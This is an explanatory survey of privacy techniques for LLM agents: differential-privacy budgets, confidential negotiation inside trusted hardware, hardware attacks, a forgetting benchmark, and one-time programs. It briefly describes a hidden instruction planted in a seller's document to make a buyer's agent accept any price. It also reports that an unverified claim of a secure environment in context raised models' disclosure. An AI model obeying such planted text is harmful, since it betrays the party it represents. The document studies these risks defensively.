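PrivateKube divides incoming data into blocks, such as one for each day, and gives every block its own budget. Before a job can train a model on the data, it submits a claim stating which blocks it needs and how much of their budgets it will use. PrivateKube grants the whole claim or none of it, since a job with too little budget might produce a useless result. For each block, it maintains the equation

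total = locked + unlocked + allocated + consumed

PrivateKube releases the locked part of each block's budget gradually so that early jobs can't use it all. When a block's budget runs out, PrivateKube removes the block. New data arrives in new blocks with full budgets, so the system can keep working.

PrivateKube relies on programmers to write jobs that add the right amount of noise and use no more of the privacy budget than they claimed. A company shouldn't rely on agent-written code to do this, especially if the agent also reads text from strangers. For agents, the database service itself should add the noise and deduct from the budget.

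### Privacy budgets for language-model agents

In *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents*, Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a privacy budget for one patient's medical data. The agent holds the patient's test results, and an outside service requests them so it can calculate a score, such as the risk of liver disease. The usual method adds fresh noise every time the service requests a value. The researchers' system, RootGuard, adds noise to each test result once, saves the noisy value, and uses it for every later request and calculation.

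The tests of both methods covered 21,600 sessions with GPT-5.4 nano and included versions of RootGuard that divided the budget differently. The table compares fresh noise with the full version of RootGuard under the same total budget, at a nominal ε of 0.1 per request.

| | Fresh noise each time | RootGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the medical score | 22.2% | 7.6% |
| Error in the patient's risk category | 19.2% | 7.3% |

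RootGuard was more accurate because it spent the whole budget on the first release, while the other method kept some for repeated requests. RootGuard also gave more of the budget to the test results that affected the score most.

In a separate simulation, an attacker tried to recover a test result by asking for it repeatedly. When each answer had fresh noise, the attacker's average error fell from 16.5% after one request to 5.9% after 16. When RootGuard used the same amount of noise per value, the error stayed at 22.4% because every request returned the same number.

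These results don't show how accurate a salary database would be at the same ε, because RootGuard uses a weaker form of differential privacy. Its ε applies to each step on a scale of 1,000 possible values, so two similar test results are hard to tell apart, but a very high one is easy to distinguish from a very low one. Anshumaan and colleagues also assume the software correctly identifies every sensitive value.

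*Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each document in a collection its own privacy budget and uses that budget only when the document is relevant to a question. The system gave reasonably useful answers to hundreds of questions with a total ε of about 10. If every question counted against the whole collection, similar usefulness could require an ε of 1,000. Separate budgets help most when questions concern different documents.

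An agent can also use less of its privacy budget by choosing a query that needs less noise. *PIMENTO* (Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) uses a language model to turn questions into database queries. A hospital database might offer two ways to count the patients to whom cardiologists prescribed a certain drug, one through prescriptions and one through visits. Both give the same count before noise is added, but one may need far more noise because a single record can change its result more. PIMENTO found a correct query with the least noise in 75.3% of cases. The choice of query can depend on the private data, so the system has to protect the choice too.

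### Choosing epsilon

The mathematics limits the loss for a given ε but doesn't determine which ε is acceptable, which Dwork and colleagues leave to policy. In *From One Query to Many*, Zhang (2026) found that three of five private document systems were tested mainly near an ε of 10, and that none of the five papers justified this value by the needs of a real deployment. At an ε of 10, one person's data can make an answer about 22,000 times more likely, so the person who was undecided about Ana's salary could become 99.995% sure.

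Real attacks may be much less successful than this limit allows. In two studies at an ε of 10, attacks that tried to detect whether a document was in the collection scored between 0.45 and 0.53, where random guessing scores 0.5. Zhang points out that these results are evidence only about the attacks and collections tested, and that the guarantee would permit a score of 0.99995.

The owner also has to decide what one unit of protection covers. If ε applies to a single document, the general limit for a patient with 20 documents is 20 times as high, so an ε of 10 becomes 200. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) applies the same rule to an agent's memory, where one private fact may appear in several records.

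### When the budget runs out

After the tenth answer, the agent can still use the answers it has but can't ask anything new about the same salaries. Waiting doesn't help, because nobody can take back what the service has released. If the company restored the budget of 1 every month, the total privacy loss over a year could reach 12.

Wu and colleagues' system stops using a document when that document's privacy budget runs out, so the most useful documents may disappear first. Zhang calculates how fast this happens if each document can contribute to only one answer and questions arrive at random. A document relevant to 1% of questions has a 50% chance of still being available after about 70 questions. For a document relevant to a quarter of questions, that chance falls below 50% by the third question.

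Another option is to spend the whole budget once on an artificial copy of the data with similar overall patterns. Agents can then query the copy without limit but can't recover details it doesn't preserve.

### Tasks that need one exact record

A payroll agent needs Ana's $82,000 salary figure to pay her. Differential privacy can't help, because it would hide the figure the task requires. Document systems have the same difficulty when they show their sources. Zhang proves that displaying an identifiable private document in full breaks the privacy guarantee for any useful setting, however small the rest of the privacy loss is.

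Releasing an exact record therefore requires an ordinary permission. PIMENTO can release exact records when a separate policy authorizes the recipient and purpose, and give a noisy count for the rest. A hospital could let a doctor's agent read the records of that doctor's patients while giving a researcher's agent only statistics. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) notes that nobody has yet found a way to combine a privacy budget with access permissions into one guarantee for everything an agent does during a task.

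## Showing an agent a secret it must not keep

Hiding a password or adding noise to an answer keeps the secret away from the agent. But some tasks require the agent to read the whole secret, even though the owner doesn't want the agent to keep it. An inventor selling an idea has this problem, because buyers won't pay for the idea until they have examined it, and by then they no longer need to pay.

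In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described a paradox in selling ideas: a buyer can't judge an idea's value without seeing it, but after seeing it can use it without paying. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the paradox with John Harrison, the English clockmaker who solved the problem of finding longitude at sea. Harrison revealed his clock to claim a royal reward, and it took him forty years and the help of King George III to collect it. A non-disclosure agreement would let an inventor sue, but only after discovering and proving that the buyer had used the idea. The paper proposes that AI agents negotiate inside protected hardware, which deletes what they have read if they don't reach a deal.

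### What the inventor stands to lose

Suppose an idea is worth $1 million with a buyer's investment, and the inventor could earn $200,000 from it without a buyer. In the paper's model, once a buyer has taken any part of the idea, the inventor can earn nothing more from that part.

| What happens | Inventor gets | Buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| The inventor reveals nothing | $200,000 | $0 |
| The inventor reveals half, and the buyer takes it | $100,000 | $500,000 |
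| The inventor reveals everything, and the buyer takes it | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| The two agree on a price before the buyer can take anything | $600,000 | $400,000 |

Without protection, the inventor does best by revealing nothing, and the two of them miss a joint gain of $800,000. The last row assumes that they split this gain equally. The inventor then gets the $200,000 available without a deal plus $400,000. If α is the fraction of the idea's value that the inventor could earn alone, the fraction of that value that the buyer pays the inventor is

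θ = (1 + α) / 2

With α at 0.2, θ is 0.6.

### An exchange inside protected hardware

The agents meet in a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. As *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains, the hardware encrypts the area's memory with keys that the operating system never has. It also produces an attestation, a signed fingerprint of the software loaded at the start, so people elsewhere can check which program is running before they send it anything. NVIDIA extends this protection to the graphics processors that run language models, where it covers the prompts, the generated text and the model's weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites a slowdown from this protection of under 7% for a small Llama model and almost none for a larger one.

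The exchange has five steps:

1. The inventor and the buyer check the attestation and send in their agents. The inventor's agent carries the idea, and the buyer's agent carries a spending limit.
2. The inventor's agent shows the idea to the buyer's agent.
3. The agents bargain over the price, and each accepts or exits.
4. If both accept, the environment releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the inventor.
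5. If either exits, or an agreed time runs out, the environment deletes the session, including everything the buyer's agent has read.

Step 4 requires the environment to control the money as well as the idea. Stephenson and colleagues suggest a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can release both automatically. With an ordinary bank transfer, the environment might be unable to determine whether to release the idea if the acknowledgement is lost.

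The inventor could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement about the idea without revealing anything else. But the buyer would have to know what to ask. In the paper's example, a buyer looking for a forklift receives proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline, pays for it, and finds out it is an elephant. An agent that reads the whole description wouldn't make this mistake. And even a single proven fact can be valuable to a rival. During the Second World War, news that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped other countries' programs avoid dead ends.

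A failed negotiation also reveals a little. A buyer could tell its agent to exit immediately if the invention contains no lithium, then use the agent's behavior to infer whether it does. The result of one session, deal or no deal, reveals at most one bit, though the session's length may reveal more. A buyer could learn more with each further session, so the inventor should limit the number of sessions and have failed ones end at a fixed time.

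### Agents that offer the wrong price

Stephenson and colleagues also consider a buyer's agent that aims for the right price but misses by a random amount, too low as often as too high. The inventor's agent rejects any offer below its 60% share, and the buyer overpays when the offer is too high.

Suppose an invention is equally likely to be worth any amount from nothing to $1 million. If the buyer sets no spending limit, it breaks even on average when the errors range up to $400,000 in either direction. If it caps each payment at $600,000, it can tolerate errors of up to $600,000.

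The paper concludes that a spending limit preserves most of the gains from trade, but its model doesn't support this. Half of the offers are too low, so half of the deals fail however small the errors are. The limit only changes how the two sides divide the gains from the deals that succeed. A buyer could avoid many of the failures by offering slightly more. For example, if its agent's errors never exceeded $10,000, aiming $10,000 above the agreed share would prevent every failure.

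A dishonest inventor could also cause errors deliberately. The buyer's agent has to read a document the inventor wrote, which could include a hidden instruction to accept any price. The spending limit would then be the buyer's main protection.

### Hardware that might not hold

To make theft harder, Stephenson and colleagues suggest encrypting the idea and dividing the means of unlocking it among five companies that run trusted execution environments, so that any three of them would have to cooperate to steal it. Let V be the idea's value, q the chance that somebody detects the theft, and C what each company would lose if caught. Stealing doesn't pay as long as

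(1 − q) × V/3 ≤ q × C

They put q at 4.4% and C at $7.5 billion, the estimated value of each company's business in secure computing. With these values, the scheme could protect an idea worth about $1 billion.

They call these assumptions somewhat ad hoc, and the result depends heavily on them. The 4.4% figure is based on the assumption that a conspiracy of three companies is much easier to notice than three separate break-ins. Without that assumption, q is about 1.5% and the limit falls to roughly $340 million. Dividing the secret also protects it mainly while it is stored. To read the idea, a language model needs the whole text in one place, unless the companies use slower methods that compute on the separate pieces.

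The threat of losing a $7.5 billion business may deter a company, but it might not deter an intruder or a dishonest technician. In September 2026, researchers disclosed DDRop, an attack that makes a server's processor read outdated encrypted memory as if it were current. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the attack requires control of the server's software, brief physical access and a circuit board costing under $200. It especially affects the promise to delete, because software erases memory by writing over it. If the hardware can't confirm that a write took effect, an old encrypted copy of the idea could survive.

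Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to resist attackers with physical access. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that users must also trust the cloud company to guard the machines.

Attestation also has weaknesses. *πCreds* (2026) notes that attackers with physical access can extract the keys that sign attestations, so a signature then proves nothing. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a way to redirect connections so that a user verifies a genuine machine but sends the data to a different one. An inventor with a valuable idea should therefore ask who runs the computers and where they are, as well as whether the attestation is valid.

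### Whether models respond to evidence of security

A secure environment helps the inventor only if the inventor's agent will reveal the idea there. The agent's model produces text the same way on any computer, so its only evidence of where it is running is what appears in its context.

Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested how ten models respond to such evidence. Each model played an inventor's agent answering a buyer's question about one of ten inventions. Some prompts claimed that the agent was in a trusted execution environment, and some also provided a tool that returned a passing or failing attestation. The researchers ran every combination five times, for 2,000 runs in total. Another model scored each answer from 0 (revealed nothing about the invention) to 1 (revealed everything).

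| Evidence in the context | Average of ten models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No secure environment | 0.303 | 0.184 | 0.185 | 0.294 |
| Claim of a secure environment | 0.445 | 0.237 | 0.211 | 0.569 |
| Claim and passing attestation | 0.468 | 0.640 | 0.250 | 0.163 |
| Claim and failing attestation | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.126 | 0.010 |

All ten models revealed less when the attestation failed than when they had only the claim. A passing attestation barely changed the average, but its effect varied widely between models. Seven revealed more and three revealed less, including GPT-4o, whose score fell by 71%. It's unclear why a passing attestation would make a model more guarded. Perhaps mentioning a security check made the risk more prominent.

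The effect of the bare claim is more worrying, because one unverified sentence raised average disclosure by 47%, and anyone who can write to the agent's context can add such a sentence.

The test ran outside a real trusted execution environment, with simulated attestations. Bottazzi and Park also treat disclosure as a sign that the model considers its environment secure, though a model might hold back for other reasons. They took up this question after an experiment with the board game Diplomacy, in which AI players with access to confidential negotiations formed fewer and weaker alliances than players without that access.

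An inventor could have ordinary software, rather than the model, check the attestation and give the agent the idea only if the check passes. The inventor would still need a model that reveals enough to make the sale, and the results for Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that some models would reveal too little.

### Where a secret remains in an ordinary agent

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) treats forgetting as a move in a game. A player can choose to forget something, and a promise to forget is useful because the other players can see that it has been kept. For instance, an auctioneer who provably forgets the losing bids can't exploit them in a later sale. Schlegel and Sun point out that a software agent could keep a hidden copy unless technology prevents it.

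An ordinary agent can also keep copies without anyone intending it. If the buyer's agent read the idea outside a trusted execution environment, the idea could end up in at least six places:

| Place | How the idea gets there | What removing it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The runtime adds the text for the model to read | Removing the text and any stored results computed from it |
| Summaries | Compaction restates the idea in fewer words | Finding every summary, including paraphrases |
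| Memory files | The agent saves notes for later sessions | Deleting the notes, their backups and any search index built from them |
| Provider's logs | The model provider receives each request | Relying on the provider to delete its copies |
| Other agents | The agent delegates part of the task | Searching each agent's context, memory and logs |
| Trained weights | A company trains a later model on the conversation | Retraining or altering that model |

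An agent that deletes its notes and reports that it has forgotten the idea has dealt with only part of one row of the table. The logs alone can defeat the purpose of a confidential negotiation because, as Bottazzi and Park point out, the people represented by ordinary logged agents can read every message afterwards, even if there was no deal.

### A test of forgetting on request

*GateMem* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether agents stop revealing information after someone asks them to delete it. It contains 91 long conversations set in hospitals, offices, schools and households, each with about 13 people sharing one assistant. People add facts, change who may know them and ask the assistant to forget some of those facts. The researchers ask a total of 2,218 questions at certain points in the conversations, and 763 of them concern deleted information.

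To answer those 763 questions correctly, the assistant must say that it has no such information. It fails if it repeats, confirms or reconstructs the deleted fact. For example, a pharmacist asks whether a deleted instruction was to ask for House Manager Rosa after 6 p.m., and answering "yes" would confirm it.

The table gives the failure rates when the model had the whole conversation in its context.

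| Model | Medical | Office | Education | Household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 7.8% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.0% | 6.8% | 10.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.6% | 29.3% | 29.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 26.0% | 64.9% | 64.4% | 36.4% |

These rates somewhat overstate how much the models leaked, because an assistant also fails if it refuses to answer instead of saying it has no such information. Another model scored the responses, and its labels matched those of human reviewers at least 97.7% of the time.

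Systems that store memories separately and retrieve a few for each question often did worse than models given the full conversation. In the education conversations, GPT-5.4 failed 7.8% of the time with the full conversation, 32.8% with simple retrieval and 37.2% with a memory system called A-Mem. This is probably because retrieval can find the original fact without the later request to delete it. A-Mem with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest failure rate in the benchmark, 69.4%.

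An assistant can also have a low failure rate because it remembers little. GPT-5.4 with the memory system Mem0 failed on only 5.6% of the medical deletion questions, but it correctly answered only 38.1% of the legitimate medical questions. With the full conversation, GPT-5.4 answered 91.4% of them correctly.

These figures measure how reliably a model withholds deleted facts, not whether the facts have been erased. GPT-5.4 did best when every deleted fact was still in its context, next to the request to forget it. *GateMem* acknowledges this limitation and doesn't certify that anything has been removed from databases, search indexes, caches, summaries or model weights. Withholding may be enough for a household assistant, but an inventor needs the copies deleted, because an attacker who reads the stored text doesn't have to ask the model.

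### Programs that run only once

The inventor could also let the buyer test the idea without handing it over. Suppose the idea is a formula that predicts how long a battery design will last. The inventor could give the buyer a program that contains the formula in scrambled form, tests one design, and then stops working. The buyer could then judge the formula without getting unlimited use of it.

*One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) defines a program that lets the user pick one input and receive one answer, while learning nothing else about the program. Software alone can't achieve this, because the buyer could copy the program before running it and test a second design on the copy. Code that deletes itself would delete only one copy.

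Their solution adds a very simple device called a one-time memory. It holds two keys, and the user enters 0 or 1 to receive one of them. The device never reveals the other. In simplified form, a one-time program works as follows:

1. The inventor scrambles the program so that it needs one key for each bit of the input. Each bit has two possible keys, one for 0 and one for 1.
2. The inventor puts each pair of keys in its own one-time memory and sends the devices to the buyer with the scrambled program.
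3. To test the design 101, the buyer takes the "1" key from the first device, the "0" key from the second and the "1" key from the third.
4. The program runs with these keys and gives the answer for 101.

To test 100, the buyer would need the "0" key from the third device, which no longer gives out keys. The buyer can copy the scrambled program any number of times, but each copy works only for 101.

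Goldwasser and colleagues chose such a simple device because it leaves little to attack. It does no calculations, and the scheme stays secure if memory that the device never reads doesn't leak and nobody can reset the single bit that records whether the device has been used. They considered a protected general-purpose processor with a counter, but thought it was too complex and too exposed to attack.

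In practice, researchers have had to use the more complex hardware. *One-Time Programs* (2022), a blog post with the same title, explains that nobody makes the simple devices the theory requires, and describes an attempt to use the secure hardware already in phones and cloud services instead. This hardware has to prevent its counter from being turned back, so outdated memory of the kind DDRop exploits could be a problem for it too.

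### Why quantum physics doesn't protect a fixed answer

Quantum physics seems to offer a way to do without special devices. Nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state, so a buyer couldn't copy a program stored in one. But Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila (2012), in *Quantum one-time programs*, proved that this isn't enough if the program always gives the same answer to the same input. The buyer can reuse the original:

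1. The buyer runs the program on the first design.
2. The buyer reads the answer. Reading a quantum state usually disturbs it, but here only one answer was possible, so reading it changes almost nothing.
3. The buyer runs the whole computation backwards, which quantum computers can do, and recovers the original program.
4. The buyer runs the program on the second design.

The only exceptions are programs that have nothing left to protect after one answer. If a program adds a secret number to its input, a user who enters 7 and gets 19 knows that the secret is 12. Broadbent and colleagues also showed that one-time memories solve the problem, even for programs that process quantum data.

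Running the computation backwards requires very accurate quantum hardware. *Information Theoretic One-Time Programs from Geometrically Local QNC0 Adversaries* (Stambler, 2025) shows that one-time memories are possible without special devices if attackers are limited to short quantum computations in which each part interacts only with its neighbours. The method takes exponential time, so it isn't yet practical, and it would stop being secure if attackers got better hardware for working with the quantum states they receive.

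### Programs with random answers

The reversal can fail if the program's answers are random, because reading one of many possible answers does disturb the state. Generative AI models usually choose their words partly at random, so they could be suitable. Gunn and Movassagh (2025), in *Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm*, describe a scheme for selling single uses of such a model:

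1. The seller publishes an obfuscated program, meaning one that people can run but not understand, with the model inside. The seller also gives each buyer a small quantum state for each use.
2. The buyer chooses a prompt and signs it by measuring the quantum state, which uses the state up.
3. The program checks the signature. It then computes the model's random choices from the prompt and signature together, and returns the answer.

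The buyer can't choose the randomness, and a second prompt would need a second signature. The quantum state doesn't have to grow with the model, so a small quantum device might be enough. The obfuscation is a bigger obstacle. The security proof assumes perfect obfuscation, and Stephenson and colleagues describe the best-known candidate as still largely theoretical.

The guarantee also requires every prompt to have so many possible answers that no single one is likely. A prompt for a story might meet this condition, but one asking for the capital of France would not. Adding a random number to each answer wouldn't help, because an attacker could ignore the numbers and collect the capitals. *On Best-Possible One-Time Programs* (Gupte, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that if part of the answer is always the same for a given input, an attacker can extract that part for many inputs.

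They also prove, under a standard assumption about which problems are hard for quantum computers, that no general method can turn every program into a one-time version that leaks as little as possible. The earlier paper *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (Gupte, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a program whose answers look highly random but whose one-time version reveals the whole program. Most programs therefore need randomness, but it is not always enough.

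The 2025 paper also changes what counts as one use. A user can run a quantum program and undo the run without learning anything, and no design can prevent this. The paper's definition therefore counts the answers a user has effectively learned rather than the number of times the program ran.

*Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (Liu, Raizes and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to programs that remember earlier uses. A seller could give a buyer a model that answers 1,000 questions on the buyer's own computer, with no server keeping count. The buyer couldn't return the program to an earlier state or split one conversation into two. Another version lets the buyer use the program freely and later prove how much it has cost so far. The quantum state grows very slowly with the number of permitted uses. The method would keep a record of use offline, but the proofs again assume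 perfect obfuscation.

### Running a program once and using its answer once

All of these results limit how often a program runs, but none limits what the user does with the answer. Goldwasser and colleagues' definition lets the user keep the answer, and so do the quantum versions. A buyer who has read that a battery design will last nine years can write the number down, tell a colleague or use it in other decisions.

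A one-time program therefore suits a secret that the recipient never has to read, such as the battery formula. It wouldn't help if a buyer's agent needed to examine the formula itself, because the program would then have to output the formula, and the agent could copy it.

The negotiation inside a trusted execution environment handles this case by confining the buyer's agent. The agent can copy the idea freely while it is inside, but if there is no deal, the environment deletes the agent's context, notes and messages along with the idea. This works only if the hardware stays secure and the agent has no other way to send information out. It can't work for a human buyer, whose memory nobody can delete. If there is a deal, the buyer receives an ordinary copy of the idea that no technology can take back, so the environment has to release the payment at the same moment.
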